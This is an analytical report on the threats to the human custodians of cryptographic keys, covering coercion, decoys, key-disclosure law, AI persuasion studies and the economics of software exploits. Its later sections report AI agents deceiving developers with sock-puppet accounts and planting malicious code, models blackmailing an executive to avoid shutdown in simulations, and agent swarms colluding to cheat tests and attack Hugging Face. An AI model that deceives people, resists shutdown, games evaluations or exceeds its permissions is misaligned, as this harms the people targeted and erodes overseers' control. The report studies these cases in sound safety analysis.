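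A continuing threat can also keep the victim quiet, and most of the attacks described in the interviews were never reported to the police. An employee under blackmail could keep signing things for months. Blackmail is the form of coercion an AI system could most easily use, because it requires no physical presence.

### Decoys

A duress code is a second password for use under threat. Depending on the system, it may open a decoy account, erase the real key or silently call for help. A hidden volume applies the same idea to an encrypted disk. The encryption program fills the disk's empty space with random data, and the owner can put a second encrypted area there, where it looks like more random data. One password opens harmless files, and another opens the secret ones.

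The trouble is that even perfect concealment does not make the attacker stop. Suppose he starts out 60% sure that his victim has a hidden volume. A victim with a hidden volume will give him the harmless password, and so will a victim without one. The disk looks identical in both cases. His estimate after getting the password is therefore

(0.6 × 1) ÷ (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6.

The attacker learns nothing from the victim's surrender about whether a hidden volume exists, so if he thought hurting the victim was worthwhile before, he still does. A victim who has no hidden volume is in the worst position, because he has nothing left to give up and no way to prove it.

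Decoys work better against a thief who is in a hurry and has no particular sum in mind. One man in the study by Ordekian and colleagues was stabbed in a pub by someone who had seen the bitcoin balance on his phone. A small balance might have been less tempting. The study lists empty wallets and false credentials among the reasons attacks failed, but doesn't report how often each one worked or what happened to the victims next. It also suggests that wallets could generate false proofs that they contain no funds. Attackers would presumably stop believing such proofs once they knew wallets could fake them. An attacker using a stolen tax file also already has a figure in mind.

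A code that erases the key has a different weakness. It keeps the money from the attacker but leaves the owner alone with him.

### Delays and distant co-signers

On 13 April 2026, shortly after 7 a.m., four masked people entered a family's home in the Yonne, south-east of Paris. According to the Parquet de Paris (2026), the city's prosecutor's office, they tied the father to a chair, beat him, threatened to mutilate him and demanded $400,000 in cryptocurrency. They then learned that any transfer would take seven days and that nobody could shorten the delay, so they took his partner and their 11-year-old child away as hostages.

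The father freed himself and contacted a friend, who told the police. Over the next few hours he received videos of his family in what looked like a hotel room. Officers found the hotel and freed the family at six the next morning. Seven men were in custody by the time the prosecutor issued her statement.

The delay may have saved the money, but it also turned a robbery into a kidnapping. Delays worked out better in two cases that Ordekian and colleagues found, where the victims' exchanges held large transfers for 24 hours and the victims cancelled them in time. The attackers had apparently left believing they had been paid.

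A delay can deter an attack only if the attackers know about it before they choose a victim. Shops with time-locked safes put a notice on the door for this reason. A cryptocurrency owner can't easily publicize a delay without revealing that he has something worth stealing. Waiting periods that protect a company from deceived signers, as at Drift, don't raise this problem, because nobody is physically threatening the signer.

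The same objection applies to distant co-signers. Ordekian and colleagues recommend multisig wallets partly because a victim could credibly say that he could not move the funds alone. But attackers who believe him can telephone the co-signer. Balland's kidnappers contacted a colleague directly, and most people would sign to save a friend's finger. The arrangement is more convincing if the co-signer is a company that insists on seeing the customer in person, since a telephone call would not be enough to get its signature, but the kidnappers would still have to know about that policy.

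Keeping quiet about one's holdings avoids all this, and eight of the ten interviewees recommended it, but it is less useful for people whose names are already in a stolen database.

### A password nobody can recite

In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2012), Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues wanted to teach people a password they could use but not describe, so that an attacker could not force them to reveal it. People can similarly ride a bicycle without being able to explain how.

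Their method was a computer game in which circles fall down six columns and the player presses the matching key as each one reaches the bottom. The game speeds up or slows down to keep the player at about 70% correct. It repeats a secret sequence of 30 key presses, mixed with random ones, and players are not told about the sequence. Training takes 30 to 45 minutes and contains 3,780 circles. The rules for building a sequence allow 6⁴ × 24⁶ possibilities, or about 248 billion (38 bits).

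To log in, the player spends five or six minutes on a game that mixes the secret sequence with two unfamiliar ones. The system accepts a player who does clearly better on the secret sequence.

They recruited participants online and ran three experiments:

| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after training | 35 | 79.2% correct on the secret sequence, 70.6% on others; 25 people individually identifiable |
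| One week later | 32 | 15 identifiable |
| Two weeks later, with a test twice as long | 80 | 49 identifiable |
| Attempt to extract the sequence three keys at a time | 34 | 73.9% correct on fragments of the secret sequence, 73.2% on others; no reliable difference |

People had little conscious knowledge of what they had learned. They rated the secret sequence 6.5 out of 10 for familiarity and new sequences 5.15. A captor could make a victim play the game with one candidate sequence after another, but each test takes five minutes, so 100,000 tests would take about a year and have roughly a 1 in 2.5 million chance of including the right sequence.

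The method was not ready for use as a login. It could not have told 10 of the 35 people apart from strangers straight after training, or 31 of the 80 after two weeks. Bojinov and colleagues expected longer training to help. They did not test longer fragments, which might have revealed more, and nobody in the experiments was under real pressure.

The more basic limit is that a captor may not need to know the password, because he can make the victim play the game. Bojinov and colleagues therefore designed the system for the entrance to a guarded building, where staff can see who is playing, and accept that it would fail if people could log in remotely. A cryptocurrency owner at home would be doing just that. The server also has to store the secret sequence to test for it, so an attacker could target whoever runs the server instead. A captor who has never heard of implicit learning may also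 not believe a victim who says he doesn't know his own password.

### Orders to disclose a key

A state can punish someone for withholding a key, but only within legal limits, which a kidnapper ignores. In Britain, Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities serve a notice on anyone they reasonably believe has a key, including a suspect. The notice can require that person to decrypt the material or, in some circumstances, to hand over the key. The police normally need a judge's permission to serve one. Refusal carries up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. Orders to companies such as Apple come under a different law.

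In 2010 a court sentenced Oliver Drage, a 19-year-old whom police were investigating over child abuse images, to 16 weeks' detention for refusing to reveal a 50-character password. Suspects have a reason to refuse if they expect a longer sentence for what is on the disk. In 2008 the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that notices demanding encryption keys force people to incriminate themselves, comparing an encryption key to the key of a locked drawer.

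Hidden volumes protect better against prosecutors than against kidnappers, because prosecutors have to prove that the suspect had the key in question. If he surrenders one password and they cannot show that a second exists, they have no case over the second, even if they strongly suspect it exists.

American courts disagree about whether a suspect must reveal a password. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and courts have generally taken this to cover what is in a person's mind but not physical objects. A suspect may therefore have to surrender the key to a strongbox but not the combination of a safe, and a password resembles the combination. However, under what lawyers call the foregone-conclusion doctrine, the Supreme Court has allowed the government to demand documents when it already knows that they exist and who has them, because handing them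 over reveals almost nothing new.

Courts disagree about what the government must already know. The supreme courts of New Jersey (2020) and Illinois (2023) held that the government need only show that the suspect knows the passcode. This makes an order fairly easy to get, since most people know the code to their own phone. Indiana's supreme court (2020) looked instead at the contents of the phone, and ruled for a woman whose phone police wanted to search without knowing which files they would find. Pennsylvania's supreme court (2019) refused to apply the doctrine to passwords. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the New Jersey case in 2021.

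Federal appeals courts have also disagreed about forcing suspects to unlock their phones with a fingerprint. In 2024 a court in California ruled that police could press a man's thumb to his phone because this took no thought on his part. In January 2025 a court in Washington, D.C., held that making a suspect unlock his phone with his thumb was testimony, because it showed that he controlled the phone and knew how to open it.

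Even a valid court order may not produce the key. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, said he could not remember the passwords to two encrypted drives that investigators believed held child abuse images. A judge jailed him for contempt in 2015. He was still in jail in February 2020, when an appeals court ruled that the law allowed no more than 18 months.

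## How well AI systems persuade and deceive people

Like blackmail, deceit and recruitment need no physical presence, so an AI system could attempt all three just by sending messages to a custodian.

There is much less evidence about whether AI can persuade people to take serious personal risks than about requests that require little or no sacrifice, such as changing their mind about a political question, installing an app for a friend or giving a pound to charity. A custodian who knowingly breaks the rules for using a key may lose their job or go to prison, so an AI that succeeds with opinions and small favours may still fail with custodians.

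### Against champion debaters

The strongest evidence is about changing people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

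In the opinion experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers counted only the change in ratings beyond the control group's.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion beyond the control group (points) |
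|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 12.9 |

The AI beat the 56 debaters by 4.6 points, even though they chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The researchers then gave 43 of them a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

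AI models are therefore already superhuman at one kind of persuasion, changing strangers' minds about policy in writing. Much of their advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7.

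The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more. False claims worked about as well as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

An attacker who writes to a custodian has no reason to slow the AI down. An AI caller would have to deliver its replies more slowly, because 294 words take about two minutes to speak at a normal pace. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, so their result is a poor guide to how well an AI caller would do.

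The fourth experiment asked for money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more:

21.3 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 3.2.

This is a large advantage over professionals at their own job. But the sums were tiny, the researchers had only just given the participants the money, and few people feel they must resist giving a pound to Save the Children.

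The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. Fading is a much bigger obstacle for someone who needs an accomplice for a year than for someone who needs a single approval today.

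### A friend for a week

The attackers who targeted Drift spent six months becoming trusted business partners, which is quite different from spending fourteen minutes with a stranger. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether an AI could build that kind of false relationship in romance baiting, a fraud in which a scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

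Researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in criminal compounds that run scams, most of them victims of human trafficking. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% did the early work of finding targets and winning their trust. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages.

The researchers heard of no operation that let an AI handle the whole relationship. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models. The bosses also had their most skilled people make the final request for money.

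The trial had 22 participants, mostly from a university community. Each spent at least 15 minutes a day for a week texting two strangers and believed that both were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, meaning a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps without supervision. It ran on models from the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers made it pause before replying, split up long messages and add small typing errors, and told it not to reveal that it was an AI.

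On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also rated the AI higher for trust and sent it most of their messages. Some briefly suspected that it was a machine, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. One asked outright and believed the AI when it claimed to be typing between work projects.

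With 22 people, a result of 46% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. The human partner also recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, which may explain some of the gap. Gressel and colleagues point out that their human partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice. The trial is good evidence that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week and use it to win a small favour, but weaker evidence that the AI would do better than a professional criminal.

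Even a small favour can give attackers access. One of Drift's contributors may have let the attackers in by installing what looked like a partner's app.

### Phishing and false voices at work

Phishing messages trick people into opening a link or giving away a password. Hoxhunt, a company that trains office staff to spot them, has tested AI-written phishing against messages written by its experts on its customers' employees. In 2023 the AI's messages fooled 31% fewer people than the experts' messages, but by March 2025 they fooled 24% more. These are relative figures, and only a small share of employees fell for either kind. Hoxhunt also sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to publicise alarming results.

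Academic studies have found similar results, though with volunteers. Fred Heiding and colleagues reported in late 2024 that 54% of recipients clicked a link in messages that an AI had researched and written by itself. Messages from human experts did equally well, while only 12% of recipients clicked a link in ordinary bulk phishing messages. The study had only 101 participants, and clicking a link is a smaller mistake than typing in a password.

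A larger study, published in 2025, suggests why tailored messages matter. Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing messages over eight months to about 19,500 staff at a Californian hospital system. People wrote the messages, and the most effective fooled more than 30% of recipients, while the least effective fooled less than 2%. Training reduced the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and more than half the staff had fallen for at least one message by the end. An AI can write a different message for every employee and keep sending new ones at very little cost.

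In 2024, João Figueiredo and colleagues built an automated voice caller and tested it on 240 volunteers. About half gave the caller information they were supposed to protect. Warnings lowered that share, from 77% among people who received none to 33% among those who received the most explicit one. But the secrets were invented, so the volunteers had nothing of their own to lose.

In early 2024, criminals used AI-generated fakes to trick a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, into paying out about $25 million in 15 transfers. He doubted the first e-mail, which claimed to come from the company's chief financial officer, but was reassured by a video meeting with fakes of the officer and other colleagues. The criminals did not need to make him disloyal, because he thought he was doing his job.

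### An agent that vouched for its own malware

People planned the attack on Arup and used AI as a tool. In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive strangers though nobody had told it to.

AISI tested how well seven models could break into two simulated company networks. According to its incident report, staff gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block misuse, to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the 122 test runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions against comparing the two models on these numbers because AISI did not establish that it had tested them under matching conditions.

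The worst case lasted 34 hours. A Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a real software project whose name happened to match a keyword. It wrongly inferred that infecting the project would give it control of a machine in the test. The attack then went as follows:

1. The agent researched the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, and proposed a genuine bug fix with a malicious program hidden inside.
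2. A student who had no part in the project noticed the program and posted a warning.
3. The agent denied the accusation and replaced the evidence with a harmless-looking version.
4. It used a second account, posing as an ordinary user, to claim that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The first account thanked the second for its independent check.
5. It sent files to the maintainer and another developer under invented names. Some contained malicious code, and others tried to talk them into accepting the change.

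The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the student did not realise he was arguing with an AI, and began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts disagreed with him. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment and assessing it with help from another AI model.

The agent came closest to succeeding with a very simple trick, making one opinion look like two. The trick failed because the student could test the code himself instead of deciding whom to believe. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

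AISI also gave reasons to interpret the incident cautiously. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent pursuing one plan, so they were not separate events. Staff had misconfigured the task in some runs, which made it look impossible to complete within bounds, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or attack outsiders. It was also unclear whether the agent treated its targets as real people in its reasoning.

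iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes a passage in which the agent judged that the software site was "genuinely real". Yet it appears to have concluded that the developers on the site belonged to the exercise. To investigate, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for it. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

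Experts disagree about how alarming this is. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and worries more about people who equip such systems on purpose. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks the behaviour is hard to remove, because AI companies have not managed it despite having billions of dollars at stake.

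Mitchell is right that AISI set up the conditions, but it hardly matters to a key custodian whether an agent deceives him because of its training or because a criminal told it to. The incident shows that a 2026 model can research its targets, invent witnesses and change its story under pressure, although this one did so badly enough for a student and a volunteer maintainer to stop it.

### Blackmail in simulations

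In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of simulations in which 16 models from several companies worked for fictional firms. In the best-known one, the model handled the firm's e-mail and read messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

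The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown. No real person was threatened, so the percentages measure how often a model would make a threat, not how often people would give in to it. Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 7% of runs where it stated that it was in a test.

Anthropic later reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards had stopped blackmailing in this test. Developers can evidently train a model out of one kind of bad behaviour, but a clean score is less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested. A clean score also does not guarantee good conduct elsewhere, since the newer Mythos 5 behaved badly in AISI's exercise a few months later.

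Criminals can use AI for blackmail even if it would not attempt blackmail on its own. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, decide how much to demand and write the threats. This case is better evidence than the simulations are that AI can do the practical work of blackmail. It does not establish whether AI-written threats frighten people more than threats criminals write themselves.

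### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

An attacker who targets several custodians at once must be organised as well as persuasive. The best evidence of what AI agents can organise comes from a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but one of them started a message board inside a shared software store, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring program worked.

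The agents developed something like a management structure:

- **Delegation.** One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that began with this coordinator.
- **Recruitment.** The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing allowance. They pressed these agents to run experiments that would help the group but might ruin their own chances of passing.
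- **Rules.** Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with shared equipment. In one case a stand-in announced a countdown, waited for objections, and only then replaced a missing file that belonged to an absent colleague.
- **Signatures.** After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages with private keys. At least 19 published a public key.

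These arrangements often failed. One agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, got no answer and went ahead. Another seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, a mistake human custodians also make.

OpenAI had trouble stopping the collaboration. *Scientific American* reports that after the company rebuilt the software store, cancelled the stolen passwords and deleted the board, the agents re-created it by another method.

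METR had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover, and the two organisations agreed on the questions. The broad account is still credible because the investigators had the messages themselves and could trace nearly all of them to the agents that wrote them.

Organising people would be much harder. Most of these agents ran on one model and had the same aim, to pass the exercise, so a recruiter did not have to overcome loyalty, fear or a conflicting interest. Over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack. Walker, by contrast, spent about four years assessing one friend before he asked him to spy. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*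 (2026) that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The attack therefore demonstrates one half of organisational reach, since AI agents divided up work, kept the project going when individual agents dropped out and acted together by the hundred. It does not show whether they could run hundreds of false human identities for months with consistent stories and no leaks, because Hugging Face's attackers left a huge written record and did not need to win anyone's trust.

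### Asking a custodian to betray a duty

None of these studies tested whether an AI can get a trained custodian to knowingly break a duty. A realistic trial would be hard to run ethically, because the custodian would need a real secret to protect and a real penalty for giving it up.

AISI's incident came closest to testing a gatekeeper's loyalty, because the maintainer controlled software that other people used. He refused the agent's request, but the agent had tried to fool him into accepting bad code and had not asked him to accept it knowingly. The Arup payments also involved deception. Both cases are evidence about whether people can recognise a false request, not about their loyalty.

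A much older exercise did test resolve, though with a human persuader. Starting in 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, played an AI locked in a computer, while a volunteer played a gatekeeper determined not to let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours. By his own account, Yudkowsky won three of five games, even though the gatekeepers knew exactly what he wanted and only had to keep refusing. But he never published the conversations, and the volunteers had less reason to stop replying than a key custodian would, since they risked only a bet and some pride, while a custodian who sells a key faces prison.

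Any serious attempt would also involve money. Walker's recruits and Coinbase's support agents wanted to be paid, not just persuaded. The experiments leave out bribes, so they may understate what an AI with funds could do. They also leave out colleagues, alarms and time to think, all of which help a custodian resist.

### How far persuasion can go

The evidence is incomplete, and expectations differ widely. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among six abilities, any of which could give an advanced AI decisive power. He argues that an AI far better than any human at understanding and influencing people would not need its own money, machines or hands, because it could recruit people who have them. It could also persuade its guards to release it, or a government to adopt its plan.

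This argument assumes that a persuader could be far better than the best humans. Bostrom argues that evolution had no reason to push human abilities to the limit of what is possible, and that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could acquire social skill along with other abilities. He was describing a system far more capable than any tested so far, so a failure by Mythos 5 does not refute him.

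Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to influence than most of us suppose. Communication is useful only if listeners can protect themselves from liars, so he thinks humans evolved to check what they hear against what they already believe and to ask what the speaker stands to gain. They are more careful when being wrong would do them more harm.

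Mercier's evidence comes largely from failed attempts at persuasion. An analysis of 49 field experiments found that the average effect of American campaign contact on voters' choices in general elections was about zero. During the Korean War, Chinese captors spent months indoctrinating thousands of American prisoners, but only 21 chose not to return home. Mercier adds that people often profess a false belief without acting on it. Many Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive, but almost none behaved as if it were true.

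The new experiments partly support each side. The sharp decline in Hackenburg and colleagues' results after a few months fits Mercier's view. So does the tie between the slowed-down AI and the coached debaters, since a machine that understood people much better should have won even with short messages. But nearly half of the people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with a quarter to a third of those who talked to human persuaders. Participants also failed to notice falsehoods, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people listen carefully, at least when nothing is at stake.

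Victims of romance baiting often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, which seems to contradict Mercier. The scammers manage this partly by choosing their victims. They contact huge numbers of people and quickly drop anyone who is poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They can profit from the few people they deceive even if their average effect is near zero, but a low success rate is a much bigger obstacle for a criminal who needs to deceive a particular person.

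The scammers also hide what their victims stand to lose. The victims think they are investing, just as the Arup employee thought he was obeying his chief financial officer. Mercier's careful listener compares a request with his own interests, but he can do that only if he knows what he is being asked to do. Mercier's argument is therefore stronger against an AI that openly asks a custodian to sell a key than against one that asks him to approve what looks like a routine transaction.

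## Whether people are the cheapest way to the key

Even an attacker who is good at persuading people will choose another route if it costs less. The best-documented cases show roughly what attackers have spent and whom they had to get past.

| Case | What the attackers obtained | People who had to fail | Preparation | Known cost to the attackers | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker ring, 1967–1985 | Copies of key lists | One volunteer, then three recruits | None for Walker, about four years for Whitworth | About $1 million to Walker | His ex-wife called the FBI |
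| DigiNotar, 2011 | Use of active signing keys | Nobody deceived or bribed, as far as is known | 23 days | Unknown | A repaired daily test, then a user's browser |
| Postbank, 2018 | A printed master key | Employees, the bank suspects | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
| Ronin, 2022 | Use of five signing keys | One employee | Unclear | Unknown | A customer could not withdraw money |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A copy of a signing key | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A customer's own alert |
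| Balland, 2025 | A ransom, not a key | None; the gang used force | Unknown | Unknown | A colleague called the police |
| Bybit, 2025 | Three valid approvals | One developer at a supplier, then three signers who saw a false page | 17 days | Unknown | The loss itself |
| BitLocker, reported 2026 | Copies of three recovery keys | None; Microsoft obeyed a warrant | The time to get a warrant | Little | A press report |
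| Drift, 2026 | Two valid approvals | Apparently two signers, on two occasions | About six months | More than $1 million deposited as bait | The loss itself |

In the cases where the number is known, no more than about four people had to fail, even at Ronin, which required five signatures. Most of them did not know they were helping a thief. Only Walker's ring and, if the bank is right, Postbank's employees knowingly betrayed a key, and Walker needed no persuading. DigiNotar was the only case where a routine check uncovered the intrusion before the worst of the damage.

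These cases are well known partly because people failed in them, so we can't use them to estimate how often attackers get in through people. Verizon's annual survey is a better guide, although it covers all breaches, not just thefts of keys. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, the most common way in for the first time in the survey's 19 years. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 13% began with stolen credentials and that people contributed to 62% of breaches. The categories overlap because an attack that starts with a flaw may later depend on someone's mistake.

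According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the survey covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before the most capable AI models appeared. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to organisations falling behind on software fixes than to AI. Attacking software was therefore already a strong alternative to targeting people before AI made it easier.

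### Approaching custodians one at a time

A simple model shows how much a threshold protects a key against persuasion. Suppose k of n custodians must agree. The attacker approaches them one after another, and the attack ends if any of them reports it. Each custodian agrees with probability p, reports the approach with probability r, or otherwise refuses and tells nobody.

To succeed with exactly the m-th custodian, the attacker needs that person to agree, k − 1 of the earlier ones to have agreed, and the rest to have kept quiet. Adding up the possibilities for m from k to n gives

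P(success) = Σ C(m − 1, k − 1) · p^k · (1 − p − r)^(m − k),

where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose which of the earlier custodians agreed.

If the threshold is three out of seven and p and r are both 0.2, the chance that the first three custodians all agree is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance that the attacker succeeds on the fourth approach is 3 × 0.2³ × 0.6, or 1.4%. If the attacker is willing to continue to the seventh custodian, the total chance of success is about 7%.

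| Chance that each custodian agrees (p) | Nobody reports | 5% chance of a report (r = 0.05) | 20% chance of a report (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 12% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 64% | 35% |

Nobody has measured p or r for real custodians, so the table only shows how the two interact. A threshold protects very well against a poor persuader, but the protection weakens quickly as persuasion improves. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.5 makes an attack on a single custodian ten times as likely to succeed, but when r is 0.2 it makes an attack that needs three of seven custodians roughly 180 times as likely to succeed.

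Reporting limits how often persuasion alone can succeed. If 20% of custodians always report, at most 80% can agree, so an attacker who needs three custodians has at most a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of success. With a threshold of five, the maximum falls to 0.8⁵, or 33%. Organisations can raise the reporting rate, r, fairly easily by making reports simple and never punishing a false alarm.

A very good persuader might lower r as well. At p = 0.5, cutting r from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the chance of success from 35% to 64%. Deceit lowers r because a signer who thinks a request is routine has nothing to report, while an open offer of money makes the crime obvious to everyone who hears it.

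If the attacker had an unlimited supply of custodians, quiet refusals would only slow the attack down. The chance of success would depend only on agreements and reports, and would be (p ÷ (p + r))^k. With p and r equal and k = 3, that is one in eight, however good or bad the persuader is. This suggests judging an AI persuader by how many people it wins over for each one who reports it, a ratio the persuasion experiments did not measure.

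An attacker with the organisational reach to approach all seven custodians at once may get three approvals before anyone acts on a report. In that case the column with no reporting applies, and at p = 0.2 the chance of success roughly doubles, from 7% to 15%.

The formula also assumes that the custodians' answers are independent. Suppose instead that the attacker's story has a 40% chance of fitting the circumstances, such as a change of council members. Each custodian agrees with probability 0.5 if the story fits, and nobody agrees if it doesn't. The average p is still 0.2, but the chance of success is 0.4 × 35%, or 14%, twice the earlier figure. A shared screen or supplier increases the risk further, as at Bybit.

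Two other assumptions matter for long operations. A report ends an attack only if someone acts on it, and the FBI filed Barbara Walker's report away for a month. People who have agreed to help can also change their minds, which raises the attacker's risk. If each of three accomplices had a 1% chance of confessing in any month, the probability that none confessed would be 0.99^36, or 70%, over a year but only 16% over five years. This risk is much smaller for an attacker who needs a single approval than for one who wants to read messages for years.

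### What software intrusion costs

The main alternative to getting the key from a person is to exploit a software flaw. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. An exploit is a program or technique that uses a flaw to do something the system's owner has forbidden, such as running the attacker's code.

Good exploits have been expensive. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), a study of the economics of software flaws, gives one broker's reported 2024 prices as $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit. At those prices, Walker's $1 million looks cheap. The three researchers, who all have ties to security companies, argue that attackers take the cheapest reliable path. An attacker who wants to get into a developer's account, for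 instance, may spend less by buying stolen passwords, recruiting an insider or setting up a fake company than by developing a zero-day.

AI has cut some of the costs of finding and using flaws. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes running the model a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Together, the runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost between about $420 and $830 before anyone had checked it.

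The model also turned a known flaw in Linux into a working exploit in half a day for under $1,000, though the exploit only helps someone who already has an account on the machine. More worrying for encryption, the model found weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries, the code that programs use to encrypt data and check signatures. Some would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages, which can remove the need to get the key or go through the people who guard it.

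Anthropic has a commercial interest in its model looking powerful, and it withheld most of the details because the flaws were not yet fixed. But it reported that, after several thousand scans, the model could not exploit any of the Linux kernel flaws it had found that might allow a remote attack.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, tested models from several companies on 898 real flaws. Each agent received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to build an exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases and GPT-5.5 in 120. The successful GPT-5.5 runs cost about $23 each, but an attacker has to pay for the failures too:

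898 attempts × $34.55 ÷ 120 successes ≈ $259 per working exploit.

The conditions were favourable because the companies had switched off their safeguards against misuse and the researchers had switched off the target's standard defences. Switching those defences back on cut the success rate substantially, though some exploits still worked.

Company safeguards may not matter much for long, because models that anyone can download are catching up. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around one such model. It solved 79 of the 225 *ExploitGym* tasks it was given, at an average of $4.80 a task, or about $14 per success. The paper reports 18.94 exploits per $1,000, or about $53 each, but that figure appears to treat tasks that were never run as failures. At either price, the computing cost is tiny compared with the value of most keys.

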